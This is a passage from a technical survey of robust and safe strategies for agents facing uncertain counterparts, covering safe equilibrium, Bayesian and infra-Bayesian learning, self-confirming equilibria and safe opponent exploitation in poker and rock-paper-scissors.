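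Mazumdar and colleagues also found model parameters that reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1% and meet their condition for easy computation. This is weak evidence that people reason this way, because the model has two adjustable parameters for each player and each game provides only two average frequencies to match.

### Safe equilibrium

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) assumes that the counterpart minimises the agent's payoff with probability *e* and otherwise plays a best reply to the agent. The agent plays a best reply to this mixture. The formula is the same as in contamination, but the estimate of ordinary behaviour comes from the equilibrium. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium exists for every *e*, and that finding one is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD when *e* is below 1.

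Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends.

| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. The security strategy is to always swerve. Ganzfried finds that swerving 90% of the time remains a safe equilibrium strategy for *e* up to 0.1, and that above 0.1 the agent always swerves.

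The agent is indifferent between its two actions when the counterpart goes straight 10% of the time. A hostile counterpart always goes straight. When *e* is below 0.1, the equilibrium requires a rational counterpart to go straight just often enough to bring the total to 10%. But a real counterpart has little reason to go straight less often to offset the chance that it is hostile. If *e* is 0.05 and the rational counterpart still goes straight 10% of the time, the total is 14.5% and the agent should always swerve.

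Lanzetti and colleagues object that safe equilibrium does not protect against departures from equilibrium play. Their objection holds in Chicken, at least when *e* is small, because the hostile behaviour is already part of the equilibrium and the agent has to predict the overall mixture exactly.

In other games, safe equilibrium can produce a compromise. Ganzfried describes a defender choosing which of three targets to protect. The Nash strategy is safe up to an *e* of about 0.31, a different strategy is safe from there to about 0.57, and the security strategy takes over after that.

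### Why size does not matter in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent at least the value of the game against every strategy in its ambiguity set. The set includes the counterpart's own equilibrium strategy, against which the agent can get no more than that value, so no other strategy has a better worst case, whatever the set's radius. The *e* in safe equilibrium makes no difference either, because a counterpart that maximises its own payoff also minimises the agent's.

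This argument holds only if the prediction is an equilibrium strategy. Suppose the agent in matching pennies estimates from past play that its counterpart shows heads 70% of the time. With a total-variation radius below 0.2, heads is still more likely than tails in every case the agent considers, so the agent always shows heads. Above 0.2, the agent shows each side half the time. The size of the set therefore matters even in zero-sum games when an agent tries to exploit a particular counterpart.

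### Setting the size from data

Lanzetti and colleagues leave users to tune the radius for each application, and Ganzfried suggests basing *e* on prior beliefs about the counterpart or knowledge of the field. Data can narrow the choice. *Distributionally Robust Equilibria over the Wasserstein Distance for Generalized Nash Game* (2025) builds an optimal-transport set around recorded samples of a quantity the players do not control. An agent could build a similar set around its counterpart's past actions.

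Suppose a fixed counterpart has hunted stag *n* times in a row. With 95% confidence, the agent can rule out any probability of hare above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 50 hunts this limit is 5.8%, which can serve as the radius around a prediction of "always stag". With the original payoffs, the limit must be below 25% for the agent to hunt stag, which takes 11 hunts. If hunting stag alone has a payoff of −100, the limit must be below 1/104, which takes 311 hunts.

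This calculation holds only for a fixed counterpart whose record does not come from tests it could recognise.

A radius set for another purpose may not help. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) studies games in which the radius covers changes in how the environment responds to the players' actions. An agent protected against those changes may still be unprepared for a change in its counterpart's strategy.

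Players may also need different radii. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2025) lets each player choose its own degree of protection against outside uncertainty, and Lanzetti and colleagues note that their results also allow this. But an agent then has to estimate how cautious its counterpart is in order to predict its strategy. If a vehicle expects a family to allow for an 11% chance that the vehicle will drive on, it will be wrong about a family that allows for only 2%.

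If the radius is too small, the agent's expected payoff can fall below the guaranteed level, but only gradually. With total variation, each percentage point beyond the radius can lower it by at most 1% of the gap between the chosen action's best and worst payoffs. When hunting stag alone has a payoff of −100, that gap is 104, so each extra point can lower the expected payoff by up to 1.04 a hunt. An agent that predicts stag with probability 0.995 and uses a radius of 0.004 hunts stag and expects at least 3.06. If the true probability is 0.98, its expected payoff is only 1.92, as found earlier.

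If the radius is too large, the vehicle stops for a family that would have waited, and nobody moves. But Lanzetti and colleagues also found games in which moderate robustness raised both players' payoffs. In the stag hunt with a loss of 100, the agent loses 1 by wrongly hunting hare and 103 by wrongly hunting stag, so it makes sense to err toward a larger radius. However, the agent may then never discover that its radius is too large. If both players hunt hare out of caution, each sees the other hunt hare and has no reason to think that hunting stag would have been safe.

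## Learning about a counterpart that may not fit any model

An agent that meets the same counterpart many times can revise its beliefs about the counterpart and how much caution it needs. The standard method is Bayesian learning. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the counterpart might be using. After each round, it multiplies each probability by how likely the counterpart's move was under that strategy, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a stag hunter thinks its partner is equally likely to always hunt stag or to do so half the time, at random. After five stag hunts in a row, the probability that the partner always hunts stag rises from 1/2 to 32/33.

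Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such learning can succeed even when all the players are learning about each other. Their players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small, then each player eventually predicts future play accurately, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem requires only the slightly weaker condition that no player gives zero probability to any set of courses of play that has a positive probability of happening.

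If an agent's prior lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives no probability to the partner's actual strategy, more data can make the agent more confident in a wrong model. Suppose the partner alternates between stag and hare, but the agent considers only partners with the same probability of hunting stag in every round. The agent's estimate of that probability settles near 1/2, so it hunts hare and gets 3 a round. An agent that had considered alternation would match the partner's moves, getting 4 in stag rounds and 3 in hare rounds, for an average of 3.5.

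### Why a grain of truth is hard to supply

A learning counterpart plays a best reply to its own beliefs about the agent, so the agent's prior has to cover best replies to beliefs about the agent's own best replies, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the prior does cover them. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prior covers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or forever, and that respond to any defection by defecting from then on. An agent that expects defection to start in round 20 may do best by starting in round 19, and the prior covers that strategy too. But it leaves out almost everything else a counterpart might do, including forgiving a single defection.

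John Nachbar showed in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that in many repeated games, if the players can learn to predict every strategy on a suitably varied list, at least one player's best replies fall outside that list. In matching pennies, for example, suppose both players use deterministic patterns and each has learned the other's. Each then knows the other's next coin and expects to win, but only one of them can.

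In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related problem for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose each player's payoffs in matching pennies include a small random amount that only that player knows. A rational player randomises only if two options have exactly the same expected payoff, and the random amounts make exact ties very unlikely. But if a player doesn't randomise, the other can learn to predict and exploit its moves, which gives the first player a reason to play differently. For almost every draw of the payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rule they use.

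### Programs that can predict each other

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) responded to these results with a much larger class of strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended its argument. The strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program consults the oracle on whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. The program then outputs heads half the time and tails half the time, and neither answer is false.

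The class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, as well as best replies to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class come close to Nash equilibrium play in any repeated game with computable payoffs. This is consistent with Foster and Young's result, because only countably many payoffs are computable, so a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

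The result shows that players can predict each other consistently, but it doesn't give a developer a usable prior. No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one more and more closely, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is. The result also assumes that the players share the same oracle, which is hard to justify for rivals built by different companies.

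*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe takes less to describe if its agents are similar, so the agent expects some similarity from the start.

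This can make cooperation rational in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent thinks its counterpart will match its choice with probability *r*, it expects 2*r* from cooperating and *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r* from defecting, so it cooperates if *r* is at least 3/4. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, their play approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs about itself and the others. Those beliefs may still be wrong, so an agent that mistakes a rival for a near-copy of itself may cooperate and get 0.

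### Updating a set of beliefs

An agent that doubts it has a grain of truth can use a set-valued belief, but it needs a rule for updating the set. One option is to apply Bayes' rule to every member. Suppose the set contains every fixed probability of stag from 0.5 to 0.95. Observations change none of these probabilities, so the set stays the same. An agent using maxmin would still hunt hare after seeing its partner hunt stag a thousand times.

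Another option is to discard members that predicted badly. The strictest version keeps only the member that gave the record the highest probability. This is far too sensitive, since only 0.95 would remain after a single stag hunt and only 0.5 after a single hare hunt. A milder version discards a member if it gave the record less than 5% of the probability that the best member gave it. After 13 stag hunts in a row, the lowest remaining probability of hunting stag is about 0.754, so the agent starts hunting stag. The designer also has to choose the 5% cut-off.

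Updating every member works better if each member's prediction can change with the evidence. Suppose each member starts with a record of four imaginary hunts, of which one, two or three were stag hunts, depending on the member. The probability of stag then ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 across the members. After eight real stag hunts it ranges from 0.75 to about 0.92, and the agent hunts stag without having discarded any members. All these rules assume that the record is a fair guide, so a counterpart that hunts stag only to gain trust can mislead an agent that uses any of them.

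### When information makes the agent less certain

An observation can widen the set instead of narrowing it. When this happens whatever the agent observes, statisticians call it dilation. Suppose the agent knows that its partner hunts stag 80% of the time. Before each hunt, the partner sends a blue or a green message that reveals what it will do, but the agent doesn't know whether blue means stag and green means hare, or the reverse.

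Before the message, the probability of stag is 0.8 under both codes. After a blue message, it is 1 under the first code and 0 under the second; after a green message, these probabilities are reversed. Either message therefore widens the agent's range of probabilities for stag from exactly 0.8 to everything between 0 and 1.

This also makes the agent's choices inconsistent over time. Before the message, hunting stag regardless of the colour is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 under both codes, so a maxmin agent plans to hunt stag. After either message, hunting stag is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent abandons its plan and hunts hare for 3. An agent that foresaw this would give up as much as 0.2 of its payoff to avoid receiving the message.

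Discarding bad predictors prevents this reversal but causes false confidence. A blue message has a probability of 0.8 if blue means stag and 0.2 if it means hare, so after a blue message the strict rule keeps only the code in which blue means stag. After a green message, it keeps only the code in which green means stag. Either way, the agent becomes certain that its partner will hunt stag, although the partner hunts hare one time in five.

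Theorists have proposed several ways to handle this inconsistency. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) keeps Bayes' rule and has players plan backwards, anticipating what they will want to do later. Hanany and colleagues instead change the update rule so that the original plan remains the best one.

### Infra-Bayesianism

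Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses may not include a complete description of the world. A hypothesis can be partial. For example, it can specify that a counterpart hunts stag at least 80% of the time and leave everything else open. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent could never represent the counterpart's full strategy.

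Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version simple enough to program. Each member of the agent's set is a pair (λμ, *b*). The first part is a probability distribution μ over possible histories, multiplied by a scale λ, and the second is a number called the offset. If *f* gives the payoff in each history, the member values it at

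*a*(*f*) = λ × E*μ*[*f*] + *b*

The agent's lower expectation for a policy is the smallest of these values across the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0, this rule is the same as maxmin.

The difference comes when the agent observes something. Bayes' rule would delete the branches that the observation has ruled out and scale up the rest. Here the agent leaves the remaining probabilities as they are, and adds the expected payoff from the deleted branches to the offset:

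new *b* = old *b* + λ × (expected payoff μ gave to the branches now ruled out)

In the message example, both members start with λ = 1 and *b* = 0, and the agent plans to hunt stag whatever colour the message is. The calculation after a blue message is as follows.

| | If blue means stag | If blue means hare | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability left on the blue branch** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
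| **Offset from the green branch** | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | |
| **Value of hunting stag** | 0.8 × 4 + 0 = 3.2 | 0.2 × 0 + 3.2 = 3.2 | 3.2 |
| **Value of hunting hare** | 0.8 × 3 + 0 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 3 + 3.2 = 3.8 | 2.4 |

The agent keeps to its plan, and the message no longer harms it. A final step rescales all the values together without changing their order.

However, if blue means hare, the partner is now certain to hunt hare, and the agent will get nothing. The offset of 3.2 comes from a green message that never arrived. Counting this offset makes sense for a policy the agent will follow over many hunts, since the policy earns 3.2 on average under either code, but it is harder to accept in a single encounter where a failed stag hunt would be ruinous.

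### The 2026 test agent

Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner when its set has one member. They then tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose chances of giving a reward are unknown.

In one problem, each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, possibly at an adversary's choice. The chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a round, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. But each classical agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior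 would also have chosen the second arm.

A second problem gives stronger evidence. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky.

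| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the cautious agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the correct prior. The agent learned which arm had the higher reward and then avoided it. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

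The third test was Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its moves. A counterpart that can simulate the agent does the same. In the version Aryal and colleagues used, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 10(1 − α) + 1, so the first choice is better when α is above 0.55.

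The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy. An agent that treats the contents of the boxes as already settled takes both boxes because doing so always adds $1. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Aryal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that estimate a value for each action may never settle on the best policy in such environments.

But the infra-Bayesian agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no ambiguity to guard against. The result shows that the agent can plan for an environment that responds to its policy, but not that it can discover that an environment does so.

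All of these problems are stateless: the agent's choice in one round doesn't change the situation it faces in the next. This excludes most dealings with an adaptive counterpart, including any in which one defection ends cooperation. The implementation also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret is not guaranteed to shrink to zero.

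### How caution can prevent learning

Like the agent that avoided the better arm, a cautious hunter may never find out whether hunting stag is safe. If it always hunts hare and sees only its own payoff, it gets 3 whatever its partners do, so it can't learn that stag is safe even if every partner it meets would have hunted stag.

Economists call such outcomes self-confirming equilibria. Each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs, though they can still be wrong about what untried strategies would yield. A single pessimistic belief is enough to produce such an equilibrium in the stag hunt, but ambiguity aversion also produces some that no single belief could.

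*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two players each decide whether to stop or go on. A player who stops gets 1. A player who goes on gets 2 if the other stops, and if both go on they play matching pennies for a prize of 4. Under any single belief, going on has an expected value of at least 2, because the player can choose the side more likely to win. But a maxmin player judges each option by its worst case, which is 0 for both heads and tails, so the player stops and learns nothing about how others play.

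Less extreme aversion can have the same effect. Suppose the player uses the smooth rule with φ(*x*) = *x*^(1/α) and thinks its counterparts are equally likely to all play heads or all play tails. Continuing is then worth the same as a certain payoff of 4/2^α. This is no more than 1 when α is at least 2, so the player can stop forever. A program that randomises could avoid this, since a coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 2. In the stag hunt, as noted earlier, randomising doesn't help.

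Battigalli and colleagues prove that every self-confirming equilibrium remains one when the players become more ambiguity averse. The set of equilibria can therefore grow but never shrink, and it is largest under maxmin. The theorem has three main conditions:

- each player's payoff depends only on things that player observes after the game;
- each player commits to a complete strategy before play starts;
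- the mix of strategies among the counterparts stays the same over time.

The proof compares familiar and unfamiliar strategies. A player who has used the same strategy for a long time knows its average payoff, so ambiguity aversion doesn't affect its value. The payoffs of untried strategies are still uncertain, so greater aversion can only make switching to them less attractive.

The second condition matters because the result can fail when players choose as they go. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues' 2018 paper, a player can stay out and receive 4, or go in. Going in yields nothing half the time. The other half, the player chooses between a certain 9 and a gamble that pays 36 or 1 depending on a partner's move. A moderately averse player knows it would take the gamble at that point, but from the start it values that prospect at less than 4, so it stays out. A more averse player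 would take the 9, which makes going in worth 4.5, so it goes in. Greater aversion therefore removes an equilibrium in this game. The theorem still holds if no player moves more than once in any course of play.

The result can also fail if players distrust even what they have observed. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers a player choosing between a certain 1/2 and a risky action that yields 1 if the counterpart plays L and 0 if it plays R. The player sees that the counterpart always plays L, but still imagines an adversary who can lower the probability of L from 1 to *p*, at a penalty of λ(1 − *p*)². When λ is 1, the risky action is worth 3/4 and the player keeps choosing it. When λ is below 1/2, which means more aversion to misspecification, the risky action is worth only λ and the player switches to the certain 1/2. Formenti recovers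 the result by letting players fear only possibilities that their observations cannot rule out.

### Tests the agent can afford

The easiest way out of the trap is better feedback. Battigalli and colleagues (2015) prove that if payoffs are observable and what a player learns about the others doesn't depend on its own strategy, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, however averse to ambiguity the players are. A hare hunter who can see what its partner hunted learns as much about the partner as a stag hunter would. This holds only if the partner behaves the same way in both cases, which an adaptive counterpart may not do.

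Otherwise, the agent has to try the risky action. In the original stag hunt, it could test its partner by hunting stag until the partner either hunts hare or has hunted stag 11 times. Each success earns 1 more than hunting hare would, and the single possible failure loses 3, so the agent can lose at most 3 over the whole test. Eleven successes are also enough, at the 95% confidence used earlier, to justify hunting stag with a fixed counterpart. But a partner that hunts stag 95% of the time would pass this test only 57% of the time, so an agent that can tolerate a few more failures should allow them.

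When hunting stag alone has a payoff of −100, the agent loses 103 from one failure, and the counterpart would have many chances to fail before the agent saw the 311 successes needed for the same confidence. Testing at lower stakes reduces the loss, but it helps only if the counterpart can't tell that the stakes are low or doesn't change its behaviour when they rise. The agent also has to keep checking for changes after the test.

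Testing automatically can also increase an agent's losses. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, so it keeps trying options that might be good. Wyeth and colleagues use this method to prove that players can approach equilibrium even in games whose rules they don't know. But in the bandit problem with mostly risky worlds, Thompson sampling with the correct prior had a median regret of 28.8, compared with 9.6 for the Bayesian agent that always chose the arm it thought best.

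Some tests also change the counterpart permanently. Suppose an agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma defects once to see whether its partner will punish it, and the partner responds by defecting forever. The agent gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, but 1 instead of 2 in every later round. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, the agent gains 1 from the test and then loses a total of 99. If it can, the agent would do better to watch how its partner treats others who defect.

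## Exploiting a predictable counterpart within a loss limit

An agent that has learned a model of how its counterpart plays must still decide how far to rely on it. In a zero-sum game, it has to balance the higher winnings of a best reply against the safety of an equilibrium strategy.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured what happens in poker when a player's model of the opponent is wrong. They modelled seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em, usually from five million hands each, and computed an approximate best reply to each model. The reply to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets a hand against A60, but lost an average of 0.47 a hand to the other seven programs in the test. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75 a hand.

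### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues solve a modified game in which the counterpart follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise chooses its own strategy. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. When *p* is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and when *p* is 1, it is a best reply to the model. In a zero-sum game, the agent is in effect using the contamination rule, with the model as its estimate and *e* = 1 − *p*.

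Suppose the agent plays rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1 and expects its counterpart to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the agent is right, playing paper every time earns it 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. If it is wrong and the counterpart always plays scissors, the agent loses 1 a round.

| *p* | Agent's strategy | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
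|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Rock, paper and scissors 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

When *p* is below 2/3, the counterpart's free play can cancel the surplus of rock, so the agent has nothing to exploit. Above 2/3, rock makes up more than 1/3 of the counterpart's moves whatever its free play, so the agent plays mostly paper, with some rock as a hedge against scissors. Above 8/9, the agent does better playing only paper.

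As the agent's exploitability increases, its gain rises steeply from zero to 0.167 at an exploitability of 0.333, then much more slowly to 0.25 at an exploitability of 1. The first third of the risk therefore brings two-thirds of the gain. If an agent instead randomizes between the equilibrium strategy and always playing paper, its gain rises in proportion to its exploitability, reaching only 0.083 at an exploitability of 0.333. It does worse because it still sometimes plays scissors, which loses to rock.

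Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is equally or less exploitable. The free part of the counterpart always makes the most damaging reply to the agent's strategy. If another strategy were no more exploitable and earned more against the model, it would do no worse against that free part, so the agent's strategy would not have been a best reply in the modified game.

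In poker, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* for each model so that the response's exploitability was about 0.1 small bets a hand. The restricted response to A60 won 0.58 a hand from A60 and an average of about 0.01 from the other seven programs. A near-equilibrium program won 0.09 from A60 and an average of 0.05 from the others, so the restricted response gave up a little against the others for a much larger gain against A60. An agent that switched between four restricted responses according to its results also won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition programs that it had no model of.

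Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, find it too conservative to treat the free part as a perfect adversary. If the agent is fairly confident in its model, they prefer to guard against small departures from it, and they prove that even a full best reply loses very little when the model's error is small enough. Johanson and colleagues' results are consistent with this for closely related programs. The best reply to one program won 0.075 a hand from a close relative, compared with 0.106 for the reply designed for that relative. But a counterpart that has changed its strategy may be far from the model, as the other programs were from A60.

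### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable, although the agent may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this caused restricted responses to fail in several ways. As they raised *p*, the responses kept improving against the model but eventually got worse against the program it modeled. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, a higher *p* made the agent both more exploitable and less successful. A million games of self-play by the program did not help, because the program avoided many situations and the model filled the gaps with a default action.

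In a data-biased response, the probability that the counterpart follows the model depends on how often the agent has seen it act in that situation. One version sets this probability to

*P*max × *n* / (*s* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of observations, *s* controls how quickly trust grows, and *P*max is the highest trust allowed. If *s* and *P*max are both 1, the agent gives the model no weight in a situation it has never seen, a weight of 1/2 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. This version avoided the overfitting. A similar one, in which trust rises in a straight line over the first ten observations, also worked with self-play data and did no harm with only 100 observed games, though it then gained very little. A version that fully trusted any situation it had seen even once still overfitted, so the default action was not the only problem.

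Johanson and Bowling also showed that the formula, when *P*max is 1, amounts to maxmin over a set of beliefs. Each belief starts with at most *s* imaginary observations in each situation, like the imaginary stag hunts in the earlier example, and the agent updates every belief by Bayes' rule.

Their method requires knowing which situation the counterpart was in, and in their data both players' cards were visible after each game. In ordinary poker, an agent that folds doesn't see the counterpart's cards, so it can't tell which count to increase. This is one reason opponent modelling has progressed slowly in games with hidden information. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes its effectiveness in these games as quite limited so far.

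### Limiting the loss over many rounds

An exploitability of 0.1 may look harmless in one round, but a counterpart that finds the best reply can take 0.1 every round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, solve this by adjusting the allowance as play goes on. In each round *t*, the agent picks the strategy that does best against its model among those with exploitability no higher than ε. It then updates the allowance:

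new ε = old ε + *f*(*t* + 1) + (expected payoff against the counterpart's actual move − value of the game)

The allowance grows when the agent does better than the value of the game and shrinks when it does worse. The extra term *f* lets the agent take risks before it has won anything. McCracken and Bowling use *f*(*t*) = β/*t*, where β is the gap between the value of the game and the worst possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the agent's expected loss over *t* rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*. This limit is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, and the average loss per round shrinks to zero as play continues.

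The rule was tested on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. It significantly raised the total scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. All 24 came out ahead with the rule, including five that had lost overall without it.

Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced a stricter rule in 2015, which *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes and extends. The agent keeps a running balance of "gifts", its expected gains from the counterpart's mistakes, and never risks more than the balance. In a simple game this is McCracken and Bowling's update with *f* set to zero, and the agent's total expected payoff never falls below the value of the game. When the agent cannot see everything the counterpart would have done, it avoids overcounting gifts by assuming the counterpart made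 best replies everywhere except in the moves the agent observed.

Suppose a counterpart in rock-paper-scissors can also forfeit a round, in which case it loses 1 whatever the agent plays. After one forfeit, the agent can play paper with certainty for one round, or the table's mixture of rock and paper for three rounds, without exceeding its loss limit. But ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns the counterpart the same on average against the equilibrium strategy. An agent following this rule therefore never builds up a balance or earns anything on average, even if the counterpart always plays rock.

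Jeary and Turrini object that McCracken and Bowling's rule is safe only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The proof bounds the loss over any finite number of rounds, but the bound is above zero. A more practical problem with Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule is that it needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing approximate strategy. The agent can then exploit its counterpart without falling below a payoff that its existing strategy could guarantee. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise treats the traditional standard as too strict for agents whose ordinary strategy is exploitable.

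### Low regret with almost no risk

The agent can do much better by accepting a small, fixed total loss. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies symmetric zero-sum games, in which the players have the same options and the value of the game is zero. Ordinary no-regret learning can win a steady amount per round from a weak counterpart, but over *T* rounds it may lose an amount that grows with √*T*. The paper's method also keeps regret to roughly √*T*, but its expected loss stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

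The agent plays its equilibrium strategy most of the time and follows a learning algorithm with a small probability α. When the equilibrium strategy appears, from the results so far, to be earning much less than some other fixed strategy would, the agent doubles α and restarts the learner, which begins a new stage. In units where payoffs span a range of 1, the agent can lose at most 1 in the first stage, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. It leaves a stage only after winning at least as much as it could have lost in that stage. By the fourth stage it has therefore won at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so even if it then loses 8, it is at most 1 behind overall.

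The table gives the largest total expected loss in rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs span a range of 2.

| Rounds | Fixed allowance of 0.1 a round | Allowance shrinking as 1/*t* | Doubling method | Gifts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.8 | 2 | 0 |

Against a counterpart that always plays rock, an agent that accepts a possible loss of 2 can thus win more as the number of rounds grows, while an agent that risks only gifts wins nothing.

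The method assumes that the agent sees only its own payoff, so it learns about an action only by trying it. The equilibrium strategy must therefore play every action some of the time. If it doesn't, the agent can restrict itself to the actions the strategy does play, but may miss the best way to exploit its counterpart.

The constants in the proof also make the agent very slow. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it would follow the equilibrium strategy more than 98% of the time throughout 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In 1,000-round tests on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, Müller and colleagues' agent began exploiting weak play much sooner, which suggests that the tests used bolder settings than the proof. The agent started cautiously, then won at about the same rate as an ordinary no-regret learner, without that learner's early losses.

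The loss limit holds whatever the counterpart does, but the promised winnings depend on the counterpart not reacting to the agent's play. A counterpart that notices it is losing can switch to an equilibrium strategy, and the agent can then win nothing more. Müller and colleagues do not establish how much an agent can gain from adaptive counterparts.

### Checking the strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* introduces CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), a method that limits how exploitable each strategy the agent plays can be. The paper applies it to Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds.

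1. The agent counts the counterpart's actions in 12 types of situation, such as holding a weak card while facing a raise. It puts a range around each frequency using a confidence sequence, a statistical method that stays valid however often the agent checks. Against a fixed counterpart, the chance of ever flagging a deviation falsely is at most about 5%.
2. It builds a conservative model. If the equilibrium frequency of an action is 20% and the range is 35% to 55%, the model raises the frequency by only 15 points, the smallest deviation in the range. The agent ignores any deviation that might be smaller than 10 points.
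3. It computes a restricted response to this model, starting from its current *p* and trying at most two higher values at a time.
4. It calculates the counterpart's best reply to the finished strategy. This gives the strategy's exploitability, which the agent compares with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. It plays the strategy unchanged if it is within budget, and otherwise discards it and keeps to a lower *p*.

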